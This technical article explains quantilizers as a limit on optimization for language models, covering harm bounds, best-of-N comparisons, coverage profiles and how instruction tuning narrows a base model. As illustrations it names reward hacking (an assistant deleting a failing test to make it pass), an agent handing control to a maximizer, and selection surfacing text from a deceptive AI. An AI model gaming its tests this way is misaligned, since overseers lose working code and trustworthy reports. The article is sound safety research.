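# What a quantilizer loses when its base is a narrowed instruction-tuned model

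## Quantilizers and language models as their base

A quantilizer is a design for an AI agent that limits how hard the agent optimizes. A maximizer takes the available action with the highest utility score. A quantilizer ranks actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the design in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. She was concerned about the gap between the score and what the operators want. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for causing a crash. Such a score is a proxy utility, which tracks the designers'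 wishes over most actions but can fail badly on a few.

Taylor suggested a base that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. A large language model comes close to such a base. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over sequences of text, so the prompt can serve as the decision problem and the possible responses as the actions. Most models in use today have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests and tends to concentrate their probability on a few answers.

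### The ceiling on harm

The base gives an action a with probability γ(a), and the quantilizer gives it with probability Q(a). The quantilizer ranks actions by score and adds up their base probability from the top until the total reaches q. Each action above this cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, an action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability so that Q sums to one, and every action below gets zero. Because q is a fraction of the base's probability and not of the number of actions, one very common action can fill all of it. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base can produce.

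It follows that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Actions above the cut-off meet this limit exactly, the straddling action gets at most that much, and the dropped actions get nothing. Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, with c(a) never negative, and let h be the expected harm of one draw from the base. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

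$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{h}{q}.$$

The inequality holds for every non-negative harm function c, including harms the designers never thought of, so nobody has to know c to apply it. It also holds however bad the proxy utility is. The expected harm of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the base's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times the base's.

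The condition that harm is never negative matters because the score may also miss benefits. Suppose the base's ordinary actions do large hidden harms and large hidden goods that roughly cancel. The quantilizer may then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Taylor showed that quantilizers do poorly in such cases. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, quantified the possible loss. If the hidden part of an action's value never exceeds b, and averages at least −k under the base, the quantilizer's expected hidden value can fall as low as −k/q − b(1−q)/q. With q = 0.1, b = 1 and k = 0, that is −9, even though the base's hidden value averages zero. Without an upper limit on b, there is no guarantee.

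Repeated draws also weaken the limit of 1/q. At q = 0.2, two separate draws can make a particular pair of actions 25 times as likely as under the base, and ten draws can make a particular sequence nearly ten million times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination of actions, the limit holds only when the quantilizer ranks and draws whole sequences.

Taylor also proved that, among all agents whose expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's for every non-negative harm function, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score. A harm function may put all its harm on a single action, so an agent that meets this condition cannot give any action more than 1/q times its base probability. Under those caps, an agent maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next highest, until the probability runs out, which is what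 the quantilizer does. The result suits a designer who trusts the base and knows nothing else about where harm lies. A designer who knows something about the harms may be able to do better.

### Five responses at q = 0.2

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to get a failing test to pass, and the base model has five possible responses. The proxy utility rewards a passing test and a short change, so it gives its highest score to the response that deletes the test, the only harmful one of the five.

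| Response | Base probability | Score | 0.2-quantilizer | Best of 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test | 0.02 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| Clean fix | 0.08 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.313 |
| Clumsy but working fix | 0.15 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.353 |
| Partial fix | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0.206 |
| Explains the error only | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.031 |

The first two responses account for 0.10 of the base probability, and the clumsy fix supplies the other 0.10 out of its 0.15. Dividing these probabilities by 0.2 gives the fourth column. The expected score rises from 3.74 under the base to 7.2, and the harm rate rises from 2% to 10%. That is exactly h/q, because the only harmful response ranks first. If the partial fix had been the harmful response instead, the quantilizer's harm rate would have been zero. A maximizer would delete the test every time, and so would a quantilizer with q = 0.02.

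### Running the scheme on a language model

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice one estimates the top fraction q from samples. The usual procedure is to draw n responses to the prompt, score each, and pick one at random from the best qn. With n = 50 and q = 0.2, the pick comes from the top ten. Comments in the forum thread *explained simply quantilizers* describe much the same method, along with a variant that first estimates the cut-off score and then rejects samples below it.

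Under this approximation, the chance of returning any action a is still at most γ(a)/q. Each of the n draws has at most a 1/(qn) chance of being the final pick, whatever the scores are. On average, nγ(a) of the draws are the action a, so the chance of returning a is at most nγ(a) × 1/(qn) = γ(a)/q. A small n lowers the score somewhat because the estimated cut-off is noisy, but it does not loosen the limit on harm.

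Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, objected that quantilizing a generative model gains little for the amount of sampling it requires. Keeping the top 1% of responses amounts to fewer than seven bits of selection and takes on the order of a hundred samples. He doubted that this could compete with training a larger model. One reply under his post argued that the comparison should be with agents that are not generative models, and that the larger danger is a training distribution that was unsafe from the start.

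Setting qn = 1 gives best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. By the counting argument above, the probability of returning a given output is at most N times its base probability, so N replaces 1/q in the bound. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, construct a case that comes close to this bound. An unsafe output has base probability ε and outranks the only alternative, so best-of-N returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001 and N = 10, that probability is 0.996%, just under the bound of 1%. At N = 1000, it is about 63%, while the bound is 100%.

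Best-of-N nonetheless differs from the quantilizer with q = 1/N. It still sometimes returns low-ranked responses, when all N draws are poor, as the last column of the table shows. Its expected score there is about 6.5, against the quantilizer's 7.2, at almost the same harm rate, as Taylor's optimality result would suggest. Best-of-N also stays nearer to the base on average by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio between the new distribution and the old. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds this divergence for best-of-N by log N − (N−1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares that formula with the exact divergence in two hand-picked examples, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) takes the formula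 as established. The corresponding bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/N is log N. In the five-response example, the exact values are 0.75 for best-of-5 and 1.41 for the quantilizer.

These differences are modest, and the two methods share the features that matter most here: a fixed model, a proxy that ranks its samples, and the same cap on how much any response's probability can rise. Few published experiments have tested quantilizers on language models, but many have tested best-of-N. Best-of-N results are therefore useful as indirect evidence about a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

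### Which checkpoint serves as the base

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, and three kinds matter here. A pretrained checkpoint has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* describes such models as highly capable but liable to give responses that do not fit human values. Researchers often call a pretrained checkpoint a "base model", but a quantilizer's base distribution can come from any of the three kinds. An SFT checkpoint comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model further on example responses, with the same kind of prediction loss. A preference-trained checkpoint has been trained further on people's preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons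 which responses they prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. "Instruction-tuned" covers both SFT and preference-trained checkpoints.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows the base policy to be a model from any of these stages, and the harm ceiling also applies to all of them. The choice matters more for a safety argument, because a preference-trained model has already been optimised against an imperfect reward model, and whatever errors that training exploited are part of h before the quantilizer draws its first sample. For this reason, commenters in the *explained simply quantilizers* thread recommend a model from before any reinforcement learning as the trusted distribution.

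A quantilizer's base depends on the sampling rule as well as the checkpoint. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, pretrained and fine-tuned with SFT but without RLHF, as its baseline, and always takes the most likely next token. That rule yields one response per prompt, so ranking repeated draws could not improve on the first. To collect varied candidates for human comparison, the paper samples from the five most likely tokens at each step. A quantilizer built on that rule can never return a response that needs a token outside the top five at any step.

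An SFT checkpoint looks like the natural compromise, though the case for it here rests on argument rather than measurement. Its examples come from people, or from a source that people have vetted, which keeps it near Taylor's idea of a human-like base, and no reward model has shaped it. Its harm rate h should be lower than the pretrained model's, provided the examples are mostly harmless. Since the ceiling on the quantilizer's harm rate is h/q, a lower h allows stronger selection. If SFT cuts h from 2% to 0.2%, the designer can lower q from 0.2 to 0.02 and keep the same 10% ceiling. An SFT model is also more likely to answer the question. A pretrained model may instead continue a request with more requests, or with a forum thread about it, which uses up samples without producing anything worth ranking.

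### What the ceiling leaves open

All of this concerns harm, not usefulness. A model that replies to every prompt with the same polite refusal has h = 0, so a quantilizer built on it has a harm ceiling of zero for any q, but it is useless. Taylor's optimality result does not show whether a base is useful, because it compares agents under the same caps and so takes the base as given. It also concerns the expected proxy score, which may differ from what the designers want.

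In Carey's experiments, a theoretical guarantee did not ensure that a quantilizer outperformed plain imitation of humans. He trained quantilizers on human play in three tasks drawn from simulated control and video games, each with a proxy reward that an optimizer could game. The quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three. Compared with imitation of the human players, one quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did substantially better at the hopping task, but quantilizing did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

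Selection can lower the true reward below the base's average even when every step respects the cap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes best-of-N exactly on a handful of outputs whose true reward averages 0.3085 under the base. One of its proxies scores an already common output too highly, and with that proxy the true reward only falls as N grows. The cap offers little protection there, because an output with a base probability of one half becomes certain once its probability doubles. Huang and colleagues find the same tension more generally in their upper bound on the loss relative to a better policy. One term shrinks as N grows, because the samples are more likely to include good responses, while another grows with the square root of N, because the search reaches responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

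Even with a perfect proxy, the inequality Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q limits good actions as well as harmful ones. In the coding example, the quantilizer could raise the probability of the clean fix from 8% to at most 40%. If the base had given that fix a probability of one in ten thousand, the same quantilizer would have returned it at most once in two thousand requests.

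## How a narrow base limits what top-q sampling can pick

Call an action good if it does the task well enough, and let the good mass g be the probability that one draw from the base is good. Assume for the moment that the score ranks every good action above every other action. If q is no larger than g, the top fraction q holds nothing but good actions, and the quantilizer always returns one. If q is larger than g, all the good actions fit inside the top fraction with room left over, and they make up a share g/q of it. The chance of success is therefore

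$$P(\text{good}) = \min\left(1, \frac{g}{q}\right).$$

Errors in the score can lower this figure but not raise it. Whatever the score, top-q sampling multiplies each action's base probability by at most 1/q, so good actions with a total base probability of g are picked with probability at most g/q.

At q = 0.05, a quantilizer does equally well with a base that solves a task on 90% of draws and one that solves it on 5%. Below 5%, its success rate falls in proportion to g, the share of base draws that solve the task. It is 20% at g = 0.01 and 2% at g = 0.001. Narrowing can therefore remove most of a base's probability of solving a task without hurting the quantilizer, but a small further loss can make it fail on most requests.

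Suppose further training has made the coding assistant from the failing-test example much more inclined to explain the error than to edit the code. The probabilities are invented, as before.

| Response | Score | Original base | 0.2-quantilizer on it | Narrowed base | 0.2-quantilizer on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test | 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Clean fix | 8 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
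| Clumsy but working fix | 6 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Partial fix | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Explains the error only | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Narrowing the base cuts the quantilizer's harm rate from 10% to 1%. But it also cuts the good mass, the total probability of the two working fixes, from 0.23 to 0.008, so the quantilizer returns a working fix 4% of the time instead of 90%. Lowering q to 0.01 raises that rate to 80% but also raises the harm rate to 20%. On these numbers the designer would have done better to keep the original base, because the training cut the good mass about 29-fold and the harm rate only tenfold.

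### Finding a good answer in n draws

When the designer samples from the base, they can select a good response by score only if one appears among the samples. If each independent draw has probability g of being good, the chance that at least one of n draws is good is 1 − (1 − g)^n.

| Good mass g | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | ≈100% | 299 |
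| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 29,956 |

Each tenfold drop in the base's probability of producing a good output means drawing ten times as many samples. For best-of-N with a reliable score, the table gives the success rate directly, since one good sample among the N is enough.

A quantilizer picks at random among the best qn of n draws, so a single good response has only a 1/(qn) chance of being returned. Suppose the base produces a good response with probability g = 0.001, and q = 0.01. In a thousand draws, at least one good response appears 63% of the time, but the quantilizer returns one only about 10% of the time, which is g/q. With a million draws, the figure is still 10%. More draws locate the cut-off more precisely, but only a smaller q changes what lies above it.

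At matched strength, the quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-N. When g = q = 0.001, an exact quantilizer always succeeds, while best-of-1,000 succeeds 63% of the time. Approximating the exact quantilizer takes many more draws. Drawing 100,000 samples and keeping the top hundred gives a success rate of about 96%.

All of this holds for one prompt. Across many prompts, an average can hide the loss, because good mass beyond q doesn't raise a quantilizer's success rate and so can't make up for prompts where good mass falls below q. Suppose a base has g = 0.1 on every prompt, and fine-tuning raises g to 0.9 on 70% of prompts and cuts it to 0.001 on the other 30%. The share of single draws that succeed rises from 10% to 63%, but the success rate of a quantilizer with q = 0.05 falls from 100% to just under 71%.

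Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use a measure that does reflect this kind of damage. Their response coverage is the average over prompts of 1/g, counting only optimal responses as good. This is the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, so smaller is better. In the example it rises from 10 to about 301, and nearly all of the 301 comes from the neglected 30% of prompts. They show that the probability that best-of-N fails to return an optimal response is at most the coverage divided by N. For best-of-1,000 this bound is 1% before the fine-tuning and 30% after it, when the true failure rate is about 11%.

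The g/q formula gives a similar upper bound on a quantilizer's failure rate. The failure rate on one prompt is 1 − g/q when g is below q and zero otherwise, so it never exceeds q/(4g). A quantilizer with a reliable score therefore fails with probability at most q/4 times the response coverage. If any prompt has g = 0, the response coverage is infinite and neither bound guarantees anything.

### Zero probability and very low probability

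Whether g can be exactly zero depends on how the designer samples. A language model ends each step with a softmax, which turns the network's raw scores for the tokens into probabilities, and no finite score gives a probability of zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite response that the generation rules allow therefore keeps some probability, however much fine-tuning has lowered it.

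Many sampling rules give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a response needs a discarded token, the quantilizer can't pick it, whatever the values of n and q.

Narrowing a model's distribution can make top-p sampling discard good options it would otherwise keep. Suppose that at some step a model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and that only the third token leads to a good solution. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three tokens, so the third has a probability of about 0.105 after rescaling. If fine-tuning shifts the probabilities to 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the first token alone exceeds the threshold, and the third has zero probability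 in the base. Lowering the sampling temperature has a milder effect. It raises each probability to a power and rescales, so at temperature 0.5 a token that was 100 times less likely than another becomes 10,000 times less likely, but its probability stays above zero unless the temperature is zero.

Under plain sampling, the effective support of a base is the set of actions likely enough to appear within a realistic number of draws, so it depends on the sampling budget as well as the model. With n draws, the boundary lies near a probability of 1/n. An action with that probability has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and one ten times rarer has about a 10% chance. Wu and colleagues draw the line in the same way for whole questions. They call a question accessible when the total probability of all its correct responses exceeds a chosen threshold, since a model that solves a question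 far less often than once in n attempts will rarely succeed in n attempts.

Adding up the probabilities of a response's acceptable variants matters because any particular long text is extremely unlikely, even from a model that reliably gets the answer right. Excluding a response from the effective support does harm only when all its acceptable variants are excluded too.

Finding no good response in a thousand draws from the base is only weak evidence that the base can't produce one. Good responses could still make up as much as 0.3% of the base's probability mass, because at that level a thousand draws contain none 5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.003 would then succeed on almost every request.

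### Selection as a budget of bits

An action with base probability p has a rarity of log₂(1/p) bits, and keeping the top fraction q applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection. If the selection is at least as large as the rarity, the quantilizer can return the action every time. If it falls short by k bits, the quantilizer returns the action with probability at most 2^−k.

Selecting the clean fix takes 3.6 bits if its base probability is 8%, and 13.3 bits if its base probability is one in ten thousand. Setting q = 0.2 provides 2.3 bits, which is eleven too few in the second case. Each halving of q adds one bit and doubles the upper bound on harm.

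A budget of k bits is enough for a perfect optimizer to pick one response from a list of 2^k drawn from the base, by sending the number of its choice. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 2^k. With ten bits, the optimizer has 1,024 responses to choose from. If the base produces a good response with probability 2^-13 (thirteen bits), the list contains one only about 12% of the time. On the other 88% of lists, even a perfect optimizer has no good response to pick.

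The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so small reductions compound over a long response. Suppose a good solution passes through ten decision points, and fine-tuning halves the probability of the right choice at each. The solution's probability then falls by a factor of 1,024, or ten bits, and a designer who wants the same success rate must lower q by the same factor.

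Low probability under the base also protects against harm. MIRI notes that a maximizer may be an excellent means to almost any goal, so an agent that is content with a good enough result might still build one. A quantilizer will tend not to hand its decisions to a maximizer if the base gives that act almost no probability. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn raises the corresponding worry that as q shrinks and selection reaches further into the tail of a language model, it becomes more likely to find text in the voice of a deceptive AI than in that of an unusually able human. Narrowing makes both kinds of text less probable, so the designer gains only if it reduces the probability of the harmful kind more.

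### When the samples are nearly alike

A narrow base can also defeat selection without losing any particular answer. Selection works by exploiting differences in score, so if the samples are nearly alike, the top fraction resembles the rest. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score under the base. For any distribution of scores, the expected score of a q-quantilizer exceeds the base's average by at most

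$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

A quantilizer's expected score exceeds its base's by at most σ√(1/q − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the score under the base. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the gain is the covariance, under the base γ, between the score and the density ratio Q(a)/γ(a), where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. That ratio averages 1 and never exceeds 1/q, so its variance is at most 1/q − 1. At q = 0.1, the gain is at most 3σ. If every response earns the same score, σ is zero, and the quantilizer does no better than a single draw from the base at any q.

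In the coding example, the narrowing reduces σ from 2.13 to 0.69, and the gain from a 0.2-quantilizer over its own base shrinks from 3.46 points to 0.54.

Selecting more strongly can make up for lost spread, but it weakens the limit on harm. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 scores about 1.75σ above the base's average. After a fine-tuning step that halves σ, matching the old gain requires q of about 0.0006, which raises the ceiling on harm from 10 times the base's harm rate to about 1,700 times. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and q would not have to fall as far if they had a long upper tail, but a narrowed base has probably lost some of that tail.

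Two hundred responses may differ in every sentence and still reach the same answer, in which case a score that rewards correct answers cannot separate them. Wu and colleagues found that in some models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems, the average uncertainty over the next token rose while the final answers became more concentrated. Token-level entropy can therefore miss the narrowing that matters for a quantilizer. In a task with a pass mark, the loss of spread may not matter, because a model that gives the same correct answer on every draw has σ = 0 but needs no selection.

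### The coverage profile

Good mass requires someone to say which actions are good. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure a base against a target policy instead, meaning a distribution over responses that one would like to match, such as an expert's. Write π for the target, π̂ for the base and x for a prompt. Their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

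It is the share of the target's responses that the target produces at least N times as often as the base does. Despite the name, a low value is good.

Suppose the target splits its probability evenly among four solutions, and the base gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00001. The ratios of target to base probability are 2.5, 25, 250 and 25,000. Cov₁₀ is then 75%, Cov₁₀₀ is 50% and Cov₁₀₀₀ is 25%. The last solution stays uncovered until N passes 25,000.

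The profile gives an upper bound and a worst-case lower bound on the shortfall of best-of-N, meaning how much less reward it earns than the target. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at most half of the target's responses are uncovered at level M, then best-of-N with N at least 2M ln(1/ε) falls short by at most Cov_M + ε. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that takes about 920 draws. Chen and colleagues prove that for any target and any base, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_{2N}, the profile at level 2N. The task rewards exactly those responses that the target gives at least 2N times as often as the base, and N draws from the base find one of them at most half as often as the target produces one. This lower bound is for a worst-case reward, so a base with a poor profile may still do well on a particular task if many other responses also succeed.

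The KL divergence from target to base is a poor guide here because it only averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the coverage profile describes the ratio's whole distribution. In the four-solution example, the divergence is 4.95 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A second base that gives each solution a probability of about 0.0018 has the same divergence, since every ratio is then about 141. At N = 100, the first base covers two solutions and the second covers none, but at N = 1,000 the first covers three and the second covers all four.

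A small KL divergence does limit the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by (log N − 1 + 1/N). For the first base, this gives a limit of 84% at N = 1,000, where the true value is 25%. The limit is weaker for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. If the target gives a response once in a thousand draws and the base never does, the divergence is infinite, but that response adds only 0.1% to the coverage profile at every N.

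Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers and four routes from start to finish, but the training data included only one of those routes. In 90% of the graphs, a rule based on odd and even node numbers picked that route, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the computation was too hard for the models to learn. They pretrained the models on a broader mixture of graphs, then fine-tuned them on this 90/10 mixture with the ordinary next-token loss.

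The KL divergence improved throughout fine-tuning. The coverage profile was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, and then worsened as training lowered the loss by favouring the common kind at the expense of the rare one. Across checkpoints, both measures predicted pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N. The researchers then use coverage to choose among checkpoints.

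An idealized calculation shows why the two measures differ. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of graph apart can split its probability evenly between the two candidate routes, or follow the data and split it 90 to 10. The 90/10 split cuts the KL divergence from 0.69 to 0.32 nats, but it also lowers the probability of the right route in the rare graphs from 50% to 10%, which raises its surprisal from 1 bit to 3.3 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 solves every graph when its base is the evenly split model, but only a third of the rare graphs when its base is the 90/10 model.

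This is the closest of these results to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss on example responses. But the task is synthetic, and the researchers built the lopsided mixture to produce the effect, so the result shows that the mechanism can operate, not how often it does in instruction tuning. For reinforcement learning, Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a theoretical one-prompt problem in which REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind the common methods PPO and GRPO, starts from a model that often gives good responses. The expected reward rises at every step, yet the probability of the optimal response first becomes exponentially small, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The construction uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, so it also shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often it does.

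### What carries over to a quantilizer

Chen and colleagues prove their results for best-of-N, but the argument is simpler for a quantilizer. Let S be the set of responses that the target gives at least 2/q times as often as the base. The base's probability of S is then at most q/2 times the target's. The quantilizer can multiply the base's probability by at most 1/q, so it returns a response from S at most half as often as the target does. On a task that rewards only responses in S, the quantilizer therefore falls short of the target by at least half the coverage profile at level 2/q.

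The favourable direction also carries over, provided that the score equals the true reward and the reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose we delete from the target every response that it gives at least 1/q times as often as the base. What remains is within the quantilizer's cap and keeps all of the target's expected reward except the deleted responses' contribution. The quantilizer has the highest expected score of any distribution under that cap, so its expected reward is below the target's by at most Cov at level 1/q. The logarithmic factor in the best-of-N result disappears because an exact quantilizer does not depend on N random draws.

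Each extra draw increases coverage for best-of-N, but not for a quantilizer at fixed q. Both guarantees also assume a correct score, because the coverage profile depends only on probabilities and does not reflect errors in the score.

The profile can still be useful for comparing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned descendant. Chen and colleagues stress that it cannot be computed when the target is human writing, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Here the target is another model, so both sets of probabilities are available. The designer can draw responses from the pretrained model, compute each one's probability under both models, and count how often the ratio exceeds N.

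A result called the chain rule converts that count into a bound on how many good responses are undercovered. Suppose that 10% of the pretrained model's responses to each prompt are good, and that the target is the pretrained model restricted to those responses. If the fine-tuned model undercovers 0.5% of all the pretrained model's responses at level 100, then it undercovers at most 5% of the good ones at level 1,000. The percentage rises tenfold because every undercovered response might be a good one.

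Such a count is likely to overstate the loss because it is based on exact token sequences. A fine-tuned model that could reach every answer the pretrained model could, but always in the same style, would look badly narrowed. Chen and colleagues also define an answer-level profile, which compares the probabilities of final answers and ignores the reasoning that led to them. This profile is never larger than the sequence-level one, and it is enough to guarantee that best-of-N succeeds on a task that needs only the right answer. It is harder to compute because the probability of an answer is a sum over every text that ends in it, which the designer has to estimate by sampling.

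## How instruction tuning concentrates a model's outputs

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log π̂(y|x) over example prompts x and their reference responses y. A loss of this form ought to preserve variety. If the references for a prompt come from a distribution π, the expected loss on that prompt is

$$-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) \;=\; H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

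where H(π), the entropy of the references, measures how spread out they are. Training can change only the KL term, which reaches zero when the model gives every response the same probability as the source does. If SFT narrows a model, the cause must lie in the examples or in how training uses them.

### Why a loss that favours variety still narrows a model

Instruction datasets usually supply one reference response per prompt, or a handful. When a prompt has a single reference, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response all the probability. Suppose the model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the first two both lead to good answers, and the reference uses the first. A gradient step raises the score of the reference's token and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of one, the probabilities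 become 0.60, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.08. The equally good alternative loses nearly 40% of its probability, while the least likely token loses a quarter. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the point that cross-entropy raises the likelihood of the observed answer without accounting for other plausible ones. If many examples shared this context and were split evenly between the first two tokens, their gradients would balance and the two tokens would become equally likely. With one reference per prompt, the correction can come only from other prompts that resemble this one.

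The references may also come from a single source. Pretraining text has many authors, and a pretrained model spreads its probability across their habits. If annotators follow one house style, or one teacher model writes all the references, then π is itself narrow, and a model that fits it perfectly is just as narrow. A choice among ten equally common ways of laying out an answer carries 3.3 bits of entropy, which the model loses if it learns to match a dataset that uses only one of them.

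Training often makes several passes (epochs) over the same dataset. On the first pass, the model can lower its loss on an example only by using patterns that the example shares with others. On later passes, it can also memorize the example's reference response, which pushes its probability towards one. The model's entropy on similar new prompts can then fall below its log loss on them, so its likelihoods are overconfident.

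Finally, every example uses the same chat template, which is the fixed text and special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Ordinary pretraining text rarely contains these markers, so training can tie the narrow style to them and change the model's behaviour less on text without them.

Comparisons of released checkpoints do not vary the number of references, their source and the number of epochs one at a time, so how much each contributes is unsettled, but the data as a whole clearly matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces three parallel post-training lines of the open Olmo 3 family, with 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity. The same training method led to different losses of diversity depending on the composition of the data.

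The argument also predicts that SFT on varied examples need not narrow a model, and could widen one that was too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports this. It uses "mode collapse" to mean that a model's outputs resemble one another more than the target's do. Whether a model started out too uniform or too varied depended on the model and the dataset, and further fine-tuning on survey and programming data moved its diversity towards the target's in both cases. The survey models stopped training early, which limits memorization. On this evidence, a designer who wants a wide SFT base should train it on varied examples.

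### What preference training adds

Preference training can concentrate a model even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. In its standard form, RLHF looks for the distribution that maximizes the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

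If the SFT model gives two responses equally often and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, then at β = 0.05 the ratio of their probabilities becomes e⁴, or about 55 to 1. A reward model that scores one tone or layout slightly higher can thus nearly eliminate the other. This reweighting could widen the distribution if rare responses had higher rewards, but it will sharpen the distribution if the responses that were already most common have higher rewards.

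Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same solution by training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Neither method limits the increase in a response's probability to a factor of 1/q, as a quantilizer does. With rewards that span one unit and β = 0.05, the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one can in principle approach e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

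### Counting the options at each step

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing per token. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token. For a prompt x and a response of N tokens,

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right).$$

A model that always chose evenly among B tokens would have the same entropy. The researchers estimated B from 50 responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p sampling at p = 0.9. For short responses, they computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. For long ones, they used the response's average negative log-probability, which they show converges to the same value as length grows.

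One study compared pretrained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with their fully post-trained chat and instruct versions. The tasks were exam questions, writing under word bans, news writing, story writing, and prompts made of random characters. Overall, the tuned versions had branching factors two to five times lower. In the first few positions of a response, the drop could be tenfold, such as from 12 to 1.2. Tuning explained more of the variation in branching factor than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

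These ratios compound over a response. Over ten steps, three options per step give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 effective outputs, while 1.2 options per step give about six. The model with 1.2 options per step can still produce more than six different texts, but its entropy is about that of an even choice among six.

Some of the narrowing occurs without tuning. The branching factor of pretrained models also usually falls as a response goes on, even when the prompt is random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both pretrained and tuned models. Tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

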